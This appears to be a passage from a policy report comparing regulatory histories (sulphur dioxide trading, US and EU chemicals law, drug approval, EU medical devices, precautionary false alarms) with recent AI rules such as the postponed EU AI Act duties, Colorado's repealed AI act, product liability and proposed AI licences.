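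Congress wrote the cap into the statute without waiting for the monitors, and allocated permits using existing records of the fuel that plants burned. The monitors were used to check whether plants complied. The programme is therefore a good example of building reporting and limits together, with reporting starting somewhat earlier, rather than of collecting data first and legislating afterwards.

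Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, explain how the agency made honest reporting cheaper than failing to report. When a monitor breaks down, the plant must fill the gap with substitute figures, which get higher the more often the monitor fails. A careless plant therefore overstates its emissions and needs more permits. An AI law could copy this by treating a developer that doesn't record its training compute as if it had crossed the reporting threshold.

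Plants that emit more than their permits allow pay an automatic penalty, which Congress set at $2,000 a ton and linked to inflation. In 2004 the owners of four units, out of 3,391, paid about $1.4 million for 465 excess tons. Permits would have cost them about $140,000. Schakenbach and colleagues put overall compliance above 99%. They worked for the agency, so they were judging their own programme, but Schmalensee and Stavins also describe compliance as nearly 100%. Schakenbach and colleagues write that it took several years of work with the companies to bring the data up to this standard, and the limits already applied during that time.

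Power plants emitted 36% less sulphur dioxide in 2004 than in 1990, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Good monitoring doesn't explain the whole fall. Congress had deregulated railways between 1976 and 1980, which made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to plants in the East. The target, about half of 1980 emissions, was also far more ambitious than Europe's, so a forecasting error of a few per cent could not have removed the need to cut. American permit prices also fell when early information showed less demand than traders had expected, but companies could save spare permits for later years, so the permits kept some value.

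The evidence about harm is just as relevant to the evidence dilemma. Congress acted mainly to protect lakes and forests, which recovered much more slowly than scientists had expected. Schmalensee and Stavins report annual benefits of $59–116 billion, against costs of $0.5–2 billion, and over 95% of the benefits come from people breathing fewer fine particles. Most of the evidence on those particles appeared after 1990. If the government had insisted on measuring the damage to lakes first, it might have concluded that the programme wasn't worth its cost. Congress was partly lucky, and a rule can just as easily have unexpected costs. But a reporting system designed around a known harm may miss the most important one.

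### Lists of chemicals in America and Europe

Before 1976 the American government had no full list of the industrial chemicals on sale. The Toxic Substances Control Act of that year required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to compile one. Like the model registries now under discussion for AI, the inventory recorded what existed without establishing whether it was safe.

To find that out, EPA needed test results, and the act made these hard to get. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Chemical Regulation* that EPA had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before it could demand the data it needed to assess those risks. GAO noted in 2005 that the act also let companies submit new chemicals for review without testing them first, unless EPA had already issued a testing rule.

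GAO's reports show how few of the chemicals in the inventory went on to be tested and assessed. *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that EPA had complete test data for six chemicals and had not finished assessing even those. By 2006, according to GAO, EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 chemicals, or about 0.3% of the original inventory.

| Stage under the 1976 act | Number of chemicals | Date of count |
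|---|---|---|
| On the market when EPA began its reviews | about 62,000 | 1979 |
| Complete test data | 6 | 1990 |
| Testing required by EPA | fewer than 200 | 2006 |
| Production or use banned or limited | 5 chemicals or classes | 2013 |

EPA tried to work around the problem by asking companies to volunteer data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in large amounts. Many agreed, but for more than 200 of these chemicals the industry would not supply data. Even for the rest, EPA had to show an unreasonable risk before it could restrict a chemical.

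Asbestos is the clearest case of a regulator having the data but not the power to act on it. By the 1980s the evidence that asbestos was harmful was overwhelming, and in 1989 EPA banned most asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because EPA had not shown that it chose the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. From then until Congress rewrote the act in 2016, EPA banned no other existing chemical under the same provision.

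The statute only partly explains this record. Another court might have read the law more generously, and a bolder or better-funded agency might have tried again. The table also omits substances that EPA limited under other laws, such as those on air and water pollution. But these factors don't explain the shortage of test data, since the act required EPA to show a risk before it could require testing.

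The EU put the burden on companies instead. Its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH) took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical each year must register it and supply safety data, or it can't sell the chemical in the EU. Companies had to register existing chemicals in three stages, ending in 2018, generally starting with those sold in the largest amounts. By the last deadline, they had registered about 21,500 substances.

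That number isn't directly comparable with the 200 American tests. A registration may rely on old studies or on data from a similar chemical, and German authorities have found serious gaps in many of the files. REACH has also been much slower to restrict chemicals than to register them. Its list of restrictions has about 70 entries, and REACH took most of them from earlier law. Making data a condition of sale got companies to file, but officials still had to check the files and decide what to do.

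REACH is hard to place on either side of the dispute about AI. Its registration stage is meant to gather information, but it gathers so much because it can keep a product off the market. New York similarly bars developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but it collects far less information, mainly names, addresses and owners.

In 2016 Congress gave EPA the power to order tests without first finding a risk, dropped the requirement that it choose the least burdensome restriction, and made it judge new chemicals before companies could manufacture them. The agency then ran short of staff. GAO found in 2023 that EPA had missed most deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. EPA typically finished less than 10% of its new chemical reviews on time between 2017 and 2022. In 2024 it banned the one type of asbestos still in commercial use, which suggests that the new powers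 made a difference despite the delays.

### Drug laws and the disasters before them

American drug law began with information for buyers. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels and made companies disclose certain ingredients, including alcohol and opium. A company did not have to tell the government about a new medicine or show that it was safe before selling it.

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous liquid, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could begin sales after 60 days if the agency raised no objection.

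That law was still in force in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who took the drug, and asked the company about that too. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia connected thalidomide with severe birth defects. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. The FDA counted fewer than 20 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

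In 1962, Congress amended the law to require companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could sell a drug if the FDA didn't block it by a deadline. The amendments also required companies to report harmful side effects to the FDA. Compulsory incident reporting for drugs began at the same time as the strictest form of licensing, 24 years after the government first gained the power to block a new drug.

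The amendments may not have addressed the danger that led to them. In an article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, two drug researchers argue that the new law "would still not have kept thalidomide off the market", because testing would have revealed the harm only in the right strain of animal. They add that the FDA had not rejected the drug when the birth defects came to light, and might eventually have approved it. Thalidomide also worked as a sedative, so a rule about efficacy would not have stopped it. The 1938 law protected Americans by letting a cautious official hold up a drug when the company's evidence was poor. The FDA did not need its own incident database to do this, although a published incident report helped.

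Each disaster also came when a bill was already before Congress. Reformers had introduced a new drug bill in 1933, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the industry since 1959. The deaths and birth defects added some information, but they mainly won votes for the bills. A reporting system can reveal a problem sooner, but legislators may still refuse to act until the public is alarmed.

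In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effects of the 1962 amendments. He found that American companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman blamed the amendments for almost all of the fall. He calculated that patients lost more from missing new drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

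Critics raised several problems with this estimate. It counts a minor variation the same as a breakthrough, so the loss would be small if companies had mostly stopped introducing minor variations. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, where the rules were looser, though by less. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s, or become more careful after thalidomide regardless of the law. Useless drugs were also common. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged more than 1,000 ineffective.

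The smaller fall in Britain suggests that the amendments did reduce innovation, but probably by less than Peltzman thought. According to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website, policymakers gave such estimates an "exceedingly chilly reception". The essay concedes that there is no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approves or rejects drugs too readily.

Doctors can identify people whom a bad drug has injured, but patients who would have benefited from a drug that never reached the market don't know who they are. Similarly, an AI incident database could show that a licensing office had approved a dangerous model, but not that the office had refused a useful one. Even with a working reporting system, a government therefore can't tell whether its licences are too strict unless officials also study what applicants abandoned and what models do in countries without licences.

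### The European medical device regulation

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies check all but the simplest medical devices before sale. In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone, although a notified body had certified its quality system. The EU knew little about devices across the market, because national authorities kept separate records and the European database was open only to them.

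In 2017 the EU adopted a new regulation that required more clinical evidence, made every notified body reapply for permission to work, and mandated a much larger public database, EUDAMED. The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU delayed it by a year because of the pandemic.

When the EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, governments had approved only about 20 notified bodies to certify devices under it. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. More than 20,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, if manufacturers applied for new certificates in time.

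EUDAMED took even longer. TÜV NORD, a German notified body, explains that the database has six modules and that a 2024 regulation let them become compulsory one at a time. The first four, which cover companies, devices, certificates and the work of national inspectors, became mandatory on 28 May 2026, according to *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), a notice from BASG, Austria's medicines regulator. The modules for clinical studies and for incidents were still under development when the Commission confirmed the others in November 2025. The law firm Osborne Clarke expected companies to keep reporting incidents through national systems until the new module was ready. Medical Device Network, a trade publication, reported that both missing modules should become mandatory by 2027.

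The backlog of certificates arose because notified bodies lacked staff and official permission. The shortage grew worse because the pandemic prevented many factory inspections, Britain's departure from the EU removed British notified bodies from the system, and many manufacturers applied late. The missing database did not cause the backlog, since notified bodies could assess devices without it. The database might have helped officials foresee the backlog, but it would not have increased the number of assessors.

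The extension kept devices available but made patients wait years longer for the stricter checks. A rule imposed too early can end up delayed, because a government that can't enforce its deadline has to move it. EUDAMED's incident module, the part most like an AI incident database, is among the last to arrive, at least five years after the binding rules began. In the meantime, companies had national authorities to report to, which AI developers in most places do not have.

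The FRONTIER Act would allow much less time for a similar task. Auditors might have only about six months between the licensing rules and the deadline for developers' first audits. Far fewer companies would need audits, so the timetable is less unrealistic than it looks. But Europe already had an industry of device assessors in 2017, and four years was not enough to prepare it for the new rules.

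### Early warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, covers fourteen hazards on which governments acted too late. Doctors reported injuries from radiation as early as 1896. The first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, but the American government did not attempt a general ban until 1989. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. The agency says governments delayed partly because prevention has a clear and immediate cost for particular companies, while the costs of doing nothing are less visible, come later and fall on many people.

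The editors picked hazards that had proved real, so their cases can't show how often early warnings are right. They also looked for warnings that had proved wrong, and invited industry representatives to suggest some, but judged none suitable. A second volume, published in 2013, tried to address this. Most of its cases were again late responses, although five show the benefits of acting quickly, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk.

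In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of that second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. They searched books and articles for claims of "over-regulation", "health scares" and similar terms, and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most from a few authors critical of regulation.

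They then counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence had shown with "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. "High confidence" meant at least 67% on a scale they borrowed from climate science. For evidence, they consulted international scientific panels first, then national ones, then journal articles.

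Hansen and Tickner found that only four of the 88 cases on the critics' list were false alarms that led to unnecessary regulation. About a third were real dangers, and the science on another third was still unsettled. The rest were mostly scares that governments never acted on, such as the false link between the measles vaccine and autism, or cases where the critics had overlooked a second risk. Hansen and Tickner counted acid rain, which was also on the list, as a real danger because it damaged mountain forests, and later evidence on fine particles strengthens their case.

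Finding four false alarms among 88 cases doesn't show how often regulators are wrong, because the cases are a collection of complaints and nobody knows how many regulations people could have complained about. The standard of proof also makes a false alarm hard to confirm. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If half of the 29 or so unsettled cases proved harmless, and governments had regulated all of them, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 18.

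Some of their judgements are also open to dispute. They don't treat the long halt in American nuclear construction after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident as a false alarm, partly because high costs had stopped many projects before the accident. But safety rules contributed to those costs, and coal plants that ran in place of nuclear ones polluted the air.

The more serious objection is that the review leaves out products that companies abandoned on their own. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that fear of lawsuits or bad publicity can end a product, but they count only government action. They would therefore miss a drug that a company never developed because testing had become too expensive, which is the kind of loss that Peltzman tried to measure. Nobody can later show that such a drug was safe, because it was never made. The European cases are much stronger evidence that governments often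 respond late to real warnings than that acting early does little harm.

The four confirmed false alarms were also quite different. American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 because they feared a crop disease, required warnings on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and were slow to allow radiation treatment that kills germs in food. The FDA's caution about irradiation most resembles AI licensing, because the harm came from approvals the agency did not give.

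The fourth case began in January 1976, when a new kind of swine flu infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey and killed one. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some of whom died or became ill because of it, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of danger. Senior officials reportedly rejected the idea because they thought distribution would take too long. A government that prepares a licensing system but delays using it faces the same difficulty, because waiting helps only if the government can start the system faster than the danger spreads.

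American rules on bacon show that an early response can also be moderate. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which prevent deadly food poisoning in cured meat, could form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture reduced the permitted amount of nitrite, required an additive that blocks the reaction, and began extensive testing. Plants that failed could correct their methods and get technical help. Within a year of the start of testing, nearly all bacon contained no detectable amount of these carcinogens. The department used limits and monitoring together, but it had advantages that an AI regulator may lack, including a reliable test and an existing remedy.

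### How each failure came to light

When the EU's carbon market began, governments set caps using figures they could not check. The first verified reports exposed the mistake within 16 months, and governments corrected it fairly quickly because the law already required those reports and the first caps expired after three years. The device regulation was backed by reasonable information about products, but too few people were available to apply it. That failure was also easy to see, since manufacturers and hospitals complained as certificates ran out. In both cases, the government kept the binding rule and fixed what it depended on.

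In American chemicals regulation, data collection without adequate powers lasted much longer. The chemicals inventory was an incomplete guide to danger, and EPA could not demand most of the missing tests or easily act on the results it had. Congress took 40 years to change the law. It had no deadline, and companies that sold untested chemicals had little reason to ask for reform. An AI registry could also run for years with every entry filed on time but no official able to demand a test.

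Delay was the hardest problem to end without a disaster. Drug buyers had labels for 32 years before companies had to show the government that a medicine was safe, and doctors knew about the dangers of asbestos for decades before regulators acted. But an overly strict rule can last just as long, because the people it harms may never find out. Visible shortages and surpluses prompted the quick corrections in Europe, and a licence that discouraged useful AI models might produce neither.

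## Binding AI rules adopted before their supporting systems

The European Union repeated part of its experience with medical devices in July 2026, when it postponed the main duties in its AI Act six days before some of them were due to begin. The standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. Colorado postponed its AI law and then replaced it before it took effect. Both laws look premature, but a shortage of incident reports wasn't the problem in either place, which matters for deciding what should have come first.

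### Europe's missing standards

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets credit, as well as safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery. A company that sells such a system must manage its risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and check that the system complies before selling it.

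The act states these duties in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to use these standards, but if a company follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that its system meets the duties the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means, and a regulator may disagree.

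The Commission asked the two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 they reported significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with a new one covering ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. It called the subject "technically complex and novel" but set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The standards bodies missed both deadlines. They had already indicated in April 2025 that the work would run into 2026, according to Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025).

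They gave national officials three reasons in a presentation, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025): the standards were the first of their kind, agreement among so many interests took time, and many of the experts were new to drafting standards. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes over working methods.

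Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their supervisory authorities. Hanane Taidi, who heads a trade association for testing companies, explained in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that until those authorities existed, nobody could formally approve the organisations that check high-risk systems.

The EU responded with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Official sources give different adoption dates. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 29 May, but according to the text in the Official Journal, Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council approved the law on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

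| Step | Original date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards in ten areas | April 2025, then August 2025 | One published by October, the rest in development |
| Naming of national authorities | August 2025 | Many member states missed the date |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |
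| Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |

The one finished standard, EN 18286, is on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers governance, documentation and control of a system over its life. Companies have been able to rely on it since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard sets out how a company should organise its work but not how accurate a hiring tool has to be. The standards on accuracy and robustness will probably be harder to agree on.

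The delay will also have effects after the new dates, because a company that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can usually keep selling the same design without meeting them. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market, exempt, for years. Each month of delay adds to the number of exempt systems. The exemption ends when the company significantly changes the design, and developers update AI products often, so this may limit the damage.

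The new regulation is meant to prevent another shortage of assessors. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, organisations that already certify medical devices and some other products may, under certain conditions, assess AI systems in those products. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. The organisations can apply for full approval at any time, but if many apply late, the EU could face a backlog like the one it had with medical devices.

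### Why the EU postponed the duties

The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities, and the dates fit this explanation. The standards bodies had reported delays 14 months before the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. But the regulation also made changes that did not have to wait for standards. It softened a duty to train staff in AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component and simplified registration for some systems exempted from the high-risk label.

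Industry pressure explains them better. The German digital industry association Bitkom asked for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. The European Commission presented its proposal as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. Agustín Reyna, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews that the proposal was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Companies did not get everything they wanted, though. They gained 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 for products, and legislators added a new ban. The pressure is also hard to separate from the missing standards, because their lateness was the companies' best argument.

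In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo instead attributes the trouble mainly to the design of the act. Its standards have to apply across healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one field may be almost meaningless in another. Few organisations can assess a product under several EU laws at once. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard did not exist may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives.

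This view has some support. By October 2026, 14 months before the new date for high-risk uses, only one standard was ready. The Commission has been drafting interim guidelines in case the others are late again, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. But inexperienced drafters will gain experience, so extra time should solve part of the problem. The other standards will be a better test of Raposo's argument. If they are too general to settle what a hospital or a bank must do, the fault lies in the act, but if companies in different fields can use them, the trouble was mostly timing.

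For now, the most likely explanation seems to be that delays in setting up standards and authorities made the August 2026 deadline unworkable for many companies, and that industry pressure influenced how much else the EU changed.

The Commission's original proposal was closer to deliberate sequencing. According to slides circulated within the Council of the EU, the high-risk duties would have begun after the Commission confirmed that there was enough support from standards, common specifications or guidelines. The proposal also set final dates, December 2027 and August 2028, in case that confirmation never came. Parliament and the Council kept only the final dates because they wanted legal certainty.

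That certainty is useful to companies, but the original design would have let the duties begin early if the standards were ready. Its final dates would also have stopped anyone from postponing the duties indefinitely by working slowly on the standards, a real risk because companies help to write them.

### Whether the deadline produced the standards

Defenders of early rules can reply that without the AI Act, nobody would have started work on the delayed standards. The history supports this reply. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the act, and most of the committee's work on these standards responds to the Commission's request.

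The approaching deadline also seems to have sped up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures from October 2025, ten months before the duties were due. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. The aim was to have the key standards by the last quarter of 2026. The draft on quality management went to consultation soon afterwards, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026.

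Speeding up the work may have reduced the quality of the standards. If a draft skips the final vote, the committee addresses consultation comments only in the next version. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). There have also been complaints about openness, which the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to address with the bodies that draft the standards in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

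The European record therefore supports passing a law early and starting its duties later. A legislature that waited for standards before legislating might never have got them, because the law was the main reason to write them. But the interval has to be long enough for standards to be written. The AI Act had allowed two years between its entry into force and the main high-risk duties, while the first standard that companies could rely on arrived three years and five months after the first request.

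Some binding rules need much less preparation. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems for making sexual images of children, or of anyone without their consent, and gave companies about four months to comply. Companies that sell general image tools need "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, though no harmonised standard defines that phrase. The ban could start quickly because legislators could describe the harm precisely and officials can check whether a system's safeguards work. The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models also kept their original dates, and a voluntary code of practice takes the place of standards.

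This does not show that reporting should come first. The EU lacked technical standards, named authorities and approved assessors, and an incident database would not have supplied them. Incident reports might have helped the committee decide which failures its standards should cover. But the committee cited novelty, consensus and inexperience as reasons for the delay, and did not mention a lack of data about harm.

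### Colorado's repeal

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law in the United States on high-risk AI. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, healthcare and similar matters. The law required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race or age. Both groups had to report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general. Companies using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact every year.

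Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect, but they could not agree on how. In August 2025 they delayed its start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027.

The new act drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the annual assessments and the reports to the attorney general. The remaining provisions are mostly about informing individuals. Companies must tell people when an automated system plays a part in an important decision about them, and explain an unfavourable result. People can correct wrong data and request human review of the decision. Developers must still tell their customers about a system's intended uses and limits.

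Missing standards explain less here than in Europe. The 2024 act let companies base their risk programmes on a framework that NIST had published in 2023. The framework is general, but it gave companies an accepted starting point. Political opposition probably mattered more. Technology companies and investors campaigned against the act, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised the act and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

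The repeal shows the risk of adopting reporting and binding rules together. It removed the requirement to report to the attorney general along with the duty of care, although reporting would have cost companies far less. Reporting duties might be easier to keep if a legislature passed them in a separate law. The notices to individuals survived the same opposition, but they don't give the authorities information about the whole market.

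Colorado also learned very little from its first attempt. Companies there spent money preparing for duties that never began, and the state has no data on whether those duties would have reduced discrimination. In the two-period example, by contrast, a government that adopts a rule together with reporting at least learns whether the rule was needed.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

The European and Colorado laws both regulate uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, so they offer only limited evidence for or against introducing reporting systems first in frontier AI regulation.

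Frontier rules should be easier to prepare in some ways, because they apply mainly to a few large developers, which can better afford to comply before a detailed standard exists. The high-risk duties apply to companies across the economy, including small ones that can't afford a large legal department.

Standards for frontier models may be harder to write than standards for hiring systems, because employers and courts have decades of experience in measuring discrimination in hiring and nobody has comparable experience with loss of control. The models would also change while a committee debated how to test for it. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The European delay is a reason to be wary of any frontier licence that depends on a detailed standard written by consensus, but it is weak evidence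 against a narrow licence based on a few tests for specific dangers.

### Liability without a reporting system

The European Commission proposed two liability laws for AI but withdrew one of them, the AI Liability Directive, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people who sue for negligence.

The proposal relied heavily on the AI Act for its standard of care. For high-risk systems, a court could have presumed that a provider's fault caused the harm if the provider had broken certain duties in the act. Because the presumption depended on those duties, which now begin in December 2027 at the earliest, it would have had little effect until then.

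The new Product Liability Directive depends less on the AI Act. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

To see how the directive makes up for missing evidence, suppose the patient in the earlier example, whose cancer treatment Tern delayed, sues Northmoor in Germany.

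The patient may have only the hospital's letter and a news report about the failure at first. If that is enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order Northmoor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and Tern's logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If Northmoor fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that Tern was defective.

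The patient can also get that presumption by showing that Tern broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The AI Act's high-risk duties could serve as such rules, but only once they apply, so postponing them has also weakened the liability system.

The patient must still connect the defect to the delayed treatment. If such a defect typically causes this kind of harm, the court presumes the connection. Even if Northmoor discloses everything, the evidence may be too technical for the patient to prove the case. The court must then presume the defect, the connection or both, as long as the patient shows they are likely. Northmoor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

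In the earlier formula for a company's incentives, these rules raise *q*, the chance that victims sue and win. They can do this without a database or registry, so this kind of liability can be adopted before a reporting system exists.

But a presumption only settles who pays when the facts are unclear. If Northmoor loses because the court presumed a defect, other hospitals still won't know what went wrong or what to fix. Northmoor may also pay for harm its model did not cause. And a court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has, so if Northmoor never kept logs, the patient has to rely on the rule for technically difficult cases. A duty to keep records would therefore make the directive work much better.

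In most member states, the directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Frontier AI developers don't fully understand their own models, so they may often try this defence. An incident database would help victims answer it, because earlier reports of the same failure would show that the defect was discoverable.

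The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a company's lost income, which may be the most common result when an AI agent makes a mistake at work.

American courts have also begun hearing AI liability cases without waiting for reporting systems. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims that the service was a defective product. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided who was at fault. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California brought a similar case against OpenAI.

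While facing such claims, Character Technologies stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. Bad publicity and pressure from legislators may have mattered as much as the lawsuits, but neither company acted because of a government incident database.

The California family found long conversations with the chatbot on their son's phone, evidence of a kind that other victims may lack. If an AI agent damages a stranger's server, the developer and its customer hold the logs, and the victim may not know which model was responsible. Lawsuits over agents will therefore depend more on compulsory disclosure than lawsuits over chatbots have.

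### Licences and audits

No democracy appears to license frontier models as of December 2026. The European Union, California and New York put duties on the developers of these models, but none requires an official to approve a model before release. China makes companies file public AI services with the authorities before launch.

India briefly came closer than any other democracy to licensing AI models. In an advisory on 1 March 2024, its technology ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory didn't specify a test that models had to pass or set up an office to judge applications. Start-ups and investors objected, and two weeks later the ministry replaced it with a version that required labels instead of permission. The episode is good evidence that a permission requirement can't last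 without an office and criteria, but it is little evidence about how a properly prepared licence would fare.

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The law includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The delay lets companies learn the rules without being fined for mistakes, although some may put off the expensive parts of compliance until the fines begin.

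SB 813, a California bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembles Ball's proposal for private governance. Under an early version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification would have been voluntary, unlike a licence. Because each private body would have proposed its own way of judging risk, the attorney general's office would have needed enough expertise to tell a good plan from a weak one before approving the first certifier.

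The federal government is also relying on private auditors. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

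The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before anyone has settled the minimum controls to audit. This order may be reasonable, because an auditor can spend the first weeks learning how a company works. But a company that already has an auditor under contract may press for standards that suit the work they have agreed. The four-month timetable is also very short by European standards. It may be enough for a brief list of controls at six large companies, such as limits on who can approve a release and who can see a model's weights, but probably not for detailed tests of what a model can do. A company can also leave if the standards prove inconvenient, as Sexton argues about voluntary arrangements generally.

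Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to the magazine Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

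A ban avoids some of the preparation that a licence needs, because officials don't have to decide how safe is safe enough or examine applications before a deadline. If superintelligent AI could cause irreversible harm, option value is also a reason to stop it before the evidence is complete. But officials would still need a definition of each forbidden trait that they could apply to a real model, and an overly broad one could outlaw useful systems already on sale.

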